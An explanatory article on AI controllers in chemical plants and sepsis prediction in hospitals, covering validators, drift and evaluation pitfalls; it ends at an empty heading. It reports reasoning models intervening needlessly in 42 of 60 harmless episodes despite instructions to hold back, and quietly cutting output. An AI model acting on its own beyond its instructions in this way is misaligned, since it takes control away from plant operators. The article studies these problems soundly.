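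The simulated plant comes from *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, a preprint that Khalid Alhazmi of the chemical company SABIC published in August 2026. Despite official warnings about such uses, Alhazmi gave language models the job of abnormal situation management, which control-room operators normally do. The job is to notice that the plant is leaving its normal range, work out why, correct the problem if possible and shut the plant down in an orderly way if not. Engineers tune ordinary control software for the normal range. Outside it, the automation can only raise alarms and, as a last resort, trip the plant (stop it automatically). A trip prevents the immediate accident, but the plant loses production, and incidents are concentrated in shutdowns and restarts.

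The plant in the study is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that engineers derived from a real chemical process and have used since 1993 to compare control methods. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the product. Without control, the process is unstable.

### From the model to the valves

The lowest layer is regulatory control. Every 36 seconds, simple feedback loops read the measurements and move valves to keep the process at its *setpoints*, which are targets such as a certain level in a vessel.

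The reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, sits above these loops. Software calls it when a new alarm starts and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour episode. The model doesn't see the raw measurements. It receives a summary with the active alarms, the trends, the distance to each safety limit and the estimated time until the plant reaches that limit. It returns one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action from a fixed menu:

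- change one of nine setpoints;
- switch on one of two ready-made protective schemes, either "composition trims", which correct the mix of reactants, or "override loops", which cut production as a limit approaches;
- run one of four procedures that engineers have audited beforehand, such as cutting production by 25% or 50% in stages;
- do nothing;
- order a shutdown.

The model cannot move a valve directly, because the menu has no entry for that. This restriction is the main advantage of a bounded menu, because an engineer can go through a short menu and consider the worst each entry could do. If the model could issue any command, its checker would have to anticipate every possible command.

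A separate program, the validator, then checks the proposal. It first applies fixed limits on the size of a change, on how soon the model may change the same setpoint again and on the number of actions in an episode. For setpoint changes and protective schemes, it also simulates the next six hours twice, once with the action and once with the plant left as it is, which Alhazmi calls holding. It rejects the action if the simulation predicts any of these:

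- the plant trips with the action but not with holding;
- the plant trips more than 0.1 hours (six minutes) earlier than with holding;
- the action pushes a pressure or temperature margin below its minimum by more than holding would.

After a rejection, the model receives the reasons and can revise its proposal once. The simulation starts from an estimate of the plant's current state, but it has no information about the true disturbance. An operator's simulator in a real control room has the same weakness.

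The last layer is the interlocks, which shut the plant down if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if a vessel becomes too full or too empty.

In one episode, the mix of reactants shifts and a pressure alarm starts after 2.9 hours. The model tests the composition trims in the simulation and then proposes them. The validator accepts them, and they start three minutes later. The model then cuts production and adjusts the reactor level. The plant runs for the full 48 hours with the model, but trips at about six hours under regulatory control alone.

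### Results in 39 episodes

Alhazmi built 13 scenarios. In five, regulatory control is enough and the right response is not to intervene. In another five, regulatory control alone always ends in a trip. In the remaining three, the plant has to change to a product grade that regulatory control can't reach. He ran each scenario with three random seeds, which set the measurement noise, so each controller was tested on the same 39 episodes. The reference controller is regulatory control with both protective schemes switched on from the start.

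| Controller | Episodes within limits | Trips | Proposals that failed the fixed checks | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory control alone | 24 of 39 | 15 | – | – |
| Reference controller | 39 of 39 | 0 | – | – |
| Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 of 39 | 0 | 3 | $2.32 |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 of 39 | 1 | 10 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 2 | 27 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 0 | 13 | $0.07 |

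"Effort" is the amount of intermediate reasoning the provider allows. Every model did clearly better than regulatory control alone, but the differences between the models are too small to mean much.

If the 39 episodes were independent, a perfect score would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. They aren't fully independent, because the three runs of a scenario differ only in measurement noise, and Alhazmi had chosen each disturbance so that regulatory control gave the same outcome on all three. Counting each of the 13 scenarios as one independent test would raise the upper limit to about 21%.

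Supervising the plant also means meeting product targets, not just staying within safety limits. In one scenario, the plant had to lower its product grade from 54 to 40 mol%. Sonnet-5 at high effort did nothing on any of the three seeds, and the grade settled 13.6 points away from its target. The error was silent, since nothing tripped and the episodes counted as successes. The summary calculated how far the plant was from its safety limits, but for the grade it only listed the setpoint beside the measured value. Once Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the grade on all three seeds. The missing line in the summary affected the outcome more than the choice of model did.

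The model was also cautious in a way that would not set off an alarm. In the scenarios that trip regulatory control, it fed the reactor about 19% less of one reactant than the reference controller did, but peak pressure was only 23 kPa lower on average. Staff at a real plant would notice the lost output, perhaps weeks later, and might not connect it with the model.

### Three trips and 42 needless interventions

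Three of the 156 episodes under a model's supervision ended in a trip.

With the plant running at high production, Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed a shift in the reactant mix as a sticking valve. It switched on the override loops and repeatedly changed setpoints while the stripper filled up, until the interlock tripped the plant at 11.6 hours. At high effort, on the same scenario and seed, the model correctly identified the shift and switched on the composition trims. It also cut production in stages, because the trims temporarily upset the vessel levels, and the plant kept running. The difference is suggestive, but it comes from a single pair of runs, and Alhazmi doesn't claim a statistical effect.

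GLM-5.2 tripped a plant that required no intervention. The feed composition was varying at random, but regulatory control was handling it and the reactor pressure was normal. The model diagnosed several faults at once. It switched on both protective schemes, cut production and moved setpoints, and the stripper drained until the plant tripped at 16.5 hours.

In its other failed episode, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a composition problem and switched on the trims, but later changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. Its setpoint changes then overfilled the stripper. Alhazmi counts only one failure, the Sonnet-5 episode, among the scenarios that trip regulatory control. The GLM-5.2 episode therefore apparently belongs to the product-grade scenarios, where regulatory control alone makes the wrong grade but keeps running, which would mean that GLM-5.2 caused both of its trips.

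All three episodes ended at the stripper, although their diagnoses differed and Alhazmi concludes that no single mechanism recurs. The stripper is allowed to hold between 1 and 8 cubic metres, a much narrower range than the reactor's 2 to 24, so the same imbalance in flow pushes its level out of range sooner. The validator requires minimum margins for pressure and temperature, but for levels it checks only whether a trip will follow within six hours. A minimum margin for the stripper level might have helped in all three cases, though nobody has tested this.

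The models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes where the right response was to do nothing, even though their instructions called for restraint with disturbances that correct themselves. The plant stayed within limits in 41 of those 42 episodes, so a supervisor who looked only at outcomes would see almost nothing wrong.

How much this matters depends on how often a plant has harmless disturbances. Across the four configurations, the models prevented 59 of the 60 trips that would have occurred under regulatory control in the serious scenarios, and caused one trip in 60 harmless episodes. At those rates, the models would cause as many trips as they prevented in a plant with 59 harmless disturbances for every serious one. The rate of caused trips is very uncertain because it is based on a single trip, and it could be anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 9%. Still, small disturbances are surely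 far more frequent than serious ones in a well-run plant, so even a low rate of caused trips deserves as much attention as the rate of prevented trips.

### How acceptable actions add up to a trip

None of the three trips involved an action the validator had rejected. In both GLM-5.2 episodes, the trouble developed through a series of actions that each passed validation.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A tank starts half full and must not run empty. The model takes four actions, and the simulation predicts that each will lower the level by 8 points. An unseen disturbance lowers it by another 4 points each time.

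| Action | Level before | Predicted level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 42% | 38% |
| 2 | 38% | 30% | 26% |
| 3 | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| 4 | 14% | 6% | 2% |

The validator accepts all four because the simulation does not predict an empty tank in any row. The disturbance then drains the last 2% without any further action.

Two features of the check allow this. Each simulation starts from the present state, so the damage from earlier actions becomes part of the starting point. Before the fourth action, "holding" means staying at 14%, and a fall from 14% to 6% looks modest. The simulation also makes the same mistake every time, and the validator never compares its last prediction with what happened, so the errors add up, as those of the corrosion model did in the first section.

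If a trip is already coming, the six-minute rule allows an action to bring it forward by up to six minutes. This is reasonable, because a plant heading for a trip needs a supervisor who is free to try remedies that may not work. But the rule doesn't limit the total, so the lost minutes can accumulate too. Twelve such actions could bring the trip forward by more than an hour, if the action budget allowed that many.

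Alhazmi names verification of the whole trajectory as the next step, without designing it. From his failures, one can work out roughly what such a check would examine:

- It would simulate the plant as if the model had done nothing since the episode began, and compare that path with the real one. In the tank example, the simulation would show a level of 50% without the model's actions, against 2% in reality.
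- It would add up the change in every margin over the episode, including vessel levels.
- It would compare each prediction with the result, and stop the sequence if the errors kept pointing the same way. The summary already includes a flag for whether recent actions had the predicted effect, but only the model receives it.
- It would treat a changed diagnosis as a reason to pause, particularly when earlier actions were based on the old one. In these experiments, the model could not switch a protective scheme off again within an episode.

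A check like this would also raise false alarms. The composition trims disturb the vessel levels before they help, so a strict limit on total movement could stop a successful rescue halfway. A simulation that omits the true disturbance also becomes less reliable the longer it runs, which is a concern over 16 hours.

The fallback is also a problem. Stopping the model and returning the plant to regulatory control would probably have saved the plant with the random feed variation, if done early. In the Sonnet-5 episode, the plant would also have tripped under regulatory control alone. A person would have to decide what to do at short notice, after the model had already changed how the plant was running.

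### What the validator and the reasoning contributed

Alhazmi tested whether the validator was responsible for the good results. He repeated Sonnet-5's 39 high-effort episodes without the validator's six-hour simulation, and again without any validator. The plant stayed within limits in every episode of both reruns. In the original run, the simulation had rejected no proposals, and the fixed checks had rejected three that were at or just beyond a limit.

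Alhazmi reasonably takes this as evidence that the good decisions were the model's own. It also means that the validator never prevented a trip in this configuration. It may have done so for GLM-5.2, which had nine times as many proposals rejected, but he removed the validator only for Sonnet-5, so this is unknown. The menu stayed in place in all these runs, so its effect was not tested.

Alhazmi calls the validator an independent protection layer, but it is doubtful that it meets the engineering definition in the first section. The model tries out actions on the same simulation that the validator uses to approve them, so one error in the simulation can make both wrong. The interlocks are independent, and in the study they are better than real ones because they act on the true state of the simulated plant. Real interlocks depend on sensors, which can fail. Schall, in *Safe integration of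 Large Language Models into industrial process control*, studies language models that only advise and makes the more limited claim that fixed checks guard against the kinds of failure they cover.

A much simpler program, a rule table that Alhazmi wrote from general alarm practice, also kept the plant within limits. Its rules included cutting production when pressure is critical and switching on the protective schemes when alarms persist. It had the same menu, summary and validator as the models. Engineers had already designed the protective schemes, so a supervisor mainly had to switch them on. The menu included every remedy the scenarios required.

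The reasoning models did better at diagnosis. Sonnet-5 at high effort named the right cause in all 15 serious episodes, while the rule table, which was not designed to diagnose faults, did so in only two. A correct diagnosis helps the people who have to repair the fault. However, an episode counted as correct if any of up to 12 diagnoses was right, and accuracy was lower when Alhazmi scored only the final one.

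These results all come from one simulated plant with no faulty sensors. The language models may have learned about this plant in training, since engineers have published papers on it for three decades. The code and the transcripts of the models' decisions are available, so others can at least check the results.

The most important missing comparison is with human operators, whose job this is. It would be feasible, because Ung (2025) developed an open-access simulator based on the same process in a thesis on how operators use AI diagnosis during alarm floods. The thesis also examines what happens when the AI's diagnosis is wrong. The result of 39 out of 39 shows that a model can match the plant's engineered controls, but until someone tests operators and the model on the same scenarios, nobody knows whether a good shift team would have done as well.

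### Two valves on a column in Yokkaichi

The distillation column is in a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that the chemical company JSR ran until 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level has to stay steady for the product to be good, and the company wants to heat the column with waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or a sudden fall in temperature upsets this balance. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, says in its customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* that conventional automation could not maintain the balance, and operators set two valves by hand.

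The controller uses an algorithm called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It is a form of *reinforcement learning*. The program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually arrives at a policy, which is a rule that gives the valve settings for each state of the plant. The parts of the name describe how it learns:

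- "Dynamic policy programming" changes the policy in small steps, which keeps learning stable.
- "Kernel" methods estimate the value of a new state from similar states that the program has already tried.
- "Factorial" means that the program chooses a setting for each valve separately. With ten settings per valve, six valves have a million combinations, but only 60 separate settings to evaluate.

Yokogawa (2023) quotes Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara institute, who considers the design of the reward the key to the method. For example, a reward might subtract points for every percent that the level is off target and for every tonne of steam used. If steam counts too heavily, the controller will let the level drift from its target to save steam and still score well. The software would have no fault, so the engineers who set the weights have to catch this problem in testing.

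Yokogawa (2022) describes that testing, in a project that ran for 18 months from August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant from its design data, and the algorithm learned in it.
2. They ran the controller on past operating data and examined what it would have done when problems occurred.
3. They ran it on live data, checked stability and product quality, and asked experienced operators whether its instructions made sense. At this stage, Yokogawa adds, operators typed the suggested valve settings into the control system themselves.
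4. They connected it to the valves. From 17 January to 21 February 2022 it ran the column for 35 days without a break.

The third step is probably the most valuable for safety, because the controller affects the real plant but each of its outputs first goes through someone who knows the column. This step still wouldn't reveal a policy that goes wrong only in conditions that didn't occur during those weeks.

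The controller has a narrower job than Alhazmi's models but more direct access, since it sets valves, though only two. The plant staff say it keeps the level within 5% of the target. The plant kept its existing interlocks, emergency shutdown and fire protection systems, and the team had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. Unlike the validator, these safeguards don't assess each valve movement before it happens.

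During the 35 days, operators phoned one of the team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run continued, so presumably they were told no or changed their minds. The staff say the plant can always stop the AI and return to normal control, but the calls suggest that the operators weren't sure they had the authority to do so.

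For these two valves, "normal control" meant that an operator adjusted them by hand, so the fallback depends on a skill the operators no longer use every day.

### How good the evidence from the field is

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation. Yokogawa reported that the controller had kept the level stable while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, with no problems observed, and had used 40% less steam than manual control.

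These figures come from the seller and its customer. The 40% is relative to the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's steam use. Yokogawa gives no margin of error and doesn't say whether it adjusted for weather or production. The papers it cites for the algorithm concern a simulated vinyl acetate plant. IoT Analytics, a market research firm, supports the claim that this was the first formal adoption of its kind, but that isn't evidence of how well the controller works. The best evidence for the controller is probably that the plant kept using it, since a manager with an unstable column would soon have gone back to manual control.

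The two accounts also seem inconsistent on one point. In 2023 the companies said the same AI model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, and they counted this as a sign of robustness. According to the customer story, a new and more stable version started up in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both can be true if the old version would still have worked and the engineers improved it anyway. In that case, the 35-day trial tested one version and most of the following year tested another. Anyone who relies on the combined record should ask which version it describes, as they would in any management-of-change review.

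The record is also short. If problems occur at random, 35 days without one are compatible with a true rate as high as one every 12 days, at 95% confidence. A year without one is compatible with up to three a year.

Yokogawa (2025) has since announced that several FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at a larger plant, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The project went through three phases, again starting with a simulator, and kept the plant's safety functions. Yokogawa reported that the plant initially used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* repeats these figures without independently confirming them.

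Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that AI functions will be standard in CENTUM, the company's main plant control system, from 19 November 2026. This will make it easier for plants to start using AI control. The evidence from Yokkaichi covers two valves on one column after 18 months of joint work, and a plant that buys AI as a standard feature will still need to do similar work of its own.

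The German company Evonik Oxeno has been more cautious with a similar process. Its models recommend settings for a column that separates 1-butene, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports a study by Evonik's own researchers in which daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after the company introduced an operator dashboard. The two columns started from different conditions, so little can be learned about the value of direct control by comparing 6% with 40%. Evonik is working on transferring the results to its control systems automatically, which may end the operators' review.

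### Simulation and field operation as evidence of predictability

Alhazmi knows that 42 interventions were needless because he could run the same disturbance, with the same noise, without a model. Nobody can do this in Yokkaichi, so if the controller opens a steam valve on a cold night and the level stays steady, nobody can be sure whether it prevented a problem or only wasted steam. In simulation, researchers can also create serious disturbances on demand. Alhazmi had 15 episodes that were certain to trip regulatory control, whereas a well-run column might not have that many in decades.

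A real plant has conditions that the simulator's designers left out, such as fouled equipment, drifting sensors, weather and operators who make phone calls. A year of stable operation in Yokkaichi is evidence that the simulator was good enough for that column in the conditions that occurred. There is no such evidence for Alhazmi's results, and he says that no published study has measured the gap between simulation and reality for this kind of control.

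Good control can hide a developing fault. If the exchanger that supplies waste heat in Yokkaichi slowly clogs, the controller makes up for the lost heat with a little more steam, the level stays on target, and no alarm sounds. An ordinary feedback loop would do the same. An operator setting the valve by hand might notice that it needs to be further open than last month, but nobody sets it by hand any more. The safety team should track the valve positions and the steam used per tonne of butadiene, as well as the level.

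A plant can also get some of the benefits of simulation by having operators run the column by hand on randomly chosen days. Comparing those days with the others would give a fairer estimate of the steam saving than comparing with earlier years, and would show how often the controller moves a valve that an operator would have left alone. The column would use some extra steam on the manual days, but operators would get regular practice with the two valves.

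## Warning of sepsis in hospitals

Engineers in Yokkaichi could return their column to manual control for a day and compare the results. A hospital can't as easily withhold warnings about a deadly illness, so it has more trouble finding out whether the warnings help.

Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that mortality rises by 4% with each hour of delay. Doctors find sepsis hard to recognise early because signs such as fever and a fast pulse also occur in many milder illnesses.

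Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to look for sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of the country's hospitals, released version 1 in 2018. This version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies items from the patient's record, including orders for antibiotics, by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes throughout the patient's stay.

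When the score reaches a threshold, staff receive an alert. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. A nurse with several patients goes first to the one with the alert, a doctor may order blood tests and antibiotics, and the other patients wait a little longer. If a patient with early sepsis scores 4, staff receive no alert, and the screen looks the same as it would for a patient who is recovering, so it gives them no sign that a case was missed.

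### The 2021 validation at Michigan

The best-known test of version 1 is Wong, Otles and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The team took the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the scores with formal criteria for sepsis. Their totals give this table:

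| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a *sensitivity* of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were right, a *positive predictive value* of 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. A patient's chance of sepsis was about 7% before any alert. An alert raised it to 12%, and the absence of one lowered it only to 5%.

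The team also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

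Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that precedes real use. But a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Michigan also used the same threshold, six, for its alerts. Epic's point about tuning is fairer, since nobody had fitted the model to Michigan's patients.

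Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. These patients are the best argument for the model, because the other 660 patients with sepsis it flagged were treated in time anyway. To find the 183, staff would have had to examine all 6,971 patients with alerts, or about 38 for each patient found.

Even that assumes staff respond only to a patient's first alert. If they evaluated the patient at every high score to look for sepsis developing in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find each case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The work that alerts create for staff is called the *alert burden*. A heavy burden leads to alert fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. At one large health system, staff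 acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. If a model caught a third of sepsis cases and staff responded to a random 13% of its alerts, they would respond to a correct alert for only about 4% of patients with sepsis.

### New patients and an unchanged model

Within weeks, COVID-19 changed which patients were in hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The rows below show some of their weekly figures.

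| Days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which left fewer of the healthier patients. That can't explain all of it. The total fell by 3,525 patients, to 6,634. Even if none of those 3,525 would have had an alert, the 953 daily alerts would have come from only 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day among people who were sicker than the earlier patients, or sick in a different way.

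At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived, the hospital switched the alerts off. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious. They explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fevers now often came from a virus, but the model still treated them as the same evidence of bacterial infection. This mismatch is called drift, and it arose without any change to the code.

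It is less certain that the model became less accurate. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and they note that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. If so, the model still ranked patients about as well as before, but the threshold of 6 no longer suited the hospital. Michigan had good reason to stop the alerts in either case, because its nurses could not answer them all.

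A change in the mix of patients can also change how often alerts are right, even if the model's error rates stay the same. In the 2021 validation, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without. At Michigan, one would expect 66 of every 1,000 patients to have sepsis, and at these rates roughly one alert in eight would be right. If only 20 of every 1,000 had sepsis, the model would flag about 7 of them and 167 of the others, so roughly one alert in 25 would be right.

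Michigan's nurses noticed the change because the model began issuing more alerts. If alerts had become rarer, the staff might have welcomed this and reported nothing, even if the model was missing more cases. A control chart of the weekly alert share, which marks values outside the usual range, would show either a rise or a fall.

Most changes that affect a model are smaller than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues give a checklist of them in three groups: technology, patients and settings, and behaviour. A routine update to the record software can redefine a variable that the model uses, much as renaming a maintenance department can disrupt the screening of problem reports. A city hospital that buys rural practices will see different patients. When payments for sepsis rose above those for other causes of death, doctors recorded it more often. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a governing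 committee monitor accuracy and calibration, and that clinicians report when the model's predictions disagree with their own judgement. They also recommend telling staff who raise a concern what came of it, which is sensible because people who never get an answer tend to stop reporting.

### How treatment distorts the record

Hospitals normally check whether alerts are right by counting how many of the patients with alerts went on to develop sepsis. But alerts are supposed to change what happens to these patients, so they can also change the count.

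Suppose a model issues alerts for 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without further care. Staff treat them early and prevent ten cases. The record then shows 20 cases and 80 apparent false alarms, so the model's positive predictive value looks like 20% when it was really 30%. It would look even lower if staff prevented more cases. If engineers retrain the model on these records, the ten patients who avoided sepsis through early treatment will count as patients who never needed an alert. The next version may then give lower scores to similar patients.

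Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under a common research definition called Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff took a culture (a test for microbes), gave antibiotics and found signs of organ damage. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics for a borderline patient, who then meets the definition when he otherwise would not have. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) list this as a limitation of their study of two emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, and add that the orders may in turn have changed the model's scores.

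A third distortion arises even if nobody reads the alerts. Say a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. At 10:15 the score includes that order and rises above 6, and at 10:55 the patient meets the formal criteria. The model is credited with predicting sepsis 40 minutes in advance, although the doctor already suspected it. Researchers call this *label leakage*, because information about the answer is already in the inputs. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the research into this problem at Michigan, says she suspects that some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

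### Scoring only the predictions made before treatment

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of version 1's apparent accuracy came from what clinicians already knew. They used 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them involving sepsis, at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is) before the patient met the formal criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met them.

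The researchers then evaluated the same model three times, each time using only the scores up to a certain moment.

| Scores used | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The impressive result in the first row has no clinical value because it includes scores from after the sepsis was obvious to everyone. In the last row, 5% of alerts were right, about as many as if staff had picked patients at random, since 4.9% of the group had sepsis.

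Leakage probably explains only part of the Epic model's fall in AUC, because the record holds less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To check this, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The difference roughly indicates how much the Epic model relied on clinicians' actions.

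The method probably also lowers the AUC, because it gives each stay the highest score reached before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, while a typical patient without sepsis stayed for more than three days and had many more chances of a high score. The method still gives a fair picture of alerts in practice, since patients who stay longer do produce more of them. The study covers one hospital, and not every lactate test means that a doctor suspects sepsis.

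Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published positive effects on patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). This could be true even if the Michigan results are right. A doctor who orders a lactate test may not follow it up quickly, and an alert an hour later could remind someone to do so. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics when staff used the model. A hospital therefore has to measure the model's accuracy before treatment and its benefit to patients separately.

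### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model, a *gradient-boosted* model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Each hospital can train it on its own past patients, which addresses Epic's complaint about the lack of tuning. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

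The main independent test is Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). It covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems, in the months after each switched to version 2. All four had used version 1 for alerts until then, so Michigan, which was one of them, had evidently turned its alerts back on. Version 1 kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients.

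| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better everywhere. When the researchers used only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2 still had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90. This is a real improvement on version 1, which had been no better than chance before treatment.

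The thresholds show why one hospital can't copy another's settings. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and staff would see nothing on the screen to indicate this. Sepsis is also harder to predict in Michigan's patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

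The last row of the table matters when writing the operating conditions, because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour before a blood count was available, so they had no usable prediction and the study excluded them. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and 54% at Emory.

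The alert burden is still high. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested version 2 before using it. For nearly six months in 2024, the software scored patients every 15 minutes at nine hospitals without showing anyone the scores. A silent trial avoids the first two distortions, because alerts that no one sees can't change treatment. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 across 198,494 encounters. It didn't fall when they used only scores from before clinicians ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

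The AUC of 0.89 also reflects many easy decisions. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and almost none of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was again 0.75. Anyone comparing AUCs between studies should first check which patients were included, because adding healthy people raises the AUC without making the tool more useful to ward nurses.

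The definition of sepsis matters nearly as much. The same encounters contained 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 but 2,366 under the definition US hospitals use to report their quality of care. The model's AUC was higher under the second definition, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct. A vendor and a hospital could therefore report quite different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

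The warnings may also come too late. In Wong and colleagues' four health systems, the median warning came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. But *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians, surveyed about eight real cases, would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. By that standard, a warning two hours before onset would be about five hours late.

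Wong and colleagues acknowledge that Sepsis-3 also misses patients whose sepsis neither the model nor the doctors recognised, because it counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. A hospital could look for these missed patients by having doctors review a random sample of records without alerts, which is another form of blind sampling. In the 2021 validation, about 5% of stays without an alert met the formal criteria for sepsis, so a sample of 200 would contain about 11 known cases, plus any that the criteria miss.

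### TREWS and the evidence from patient outcomes

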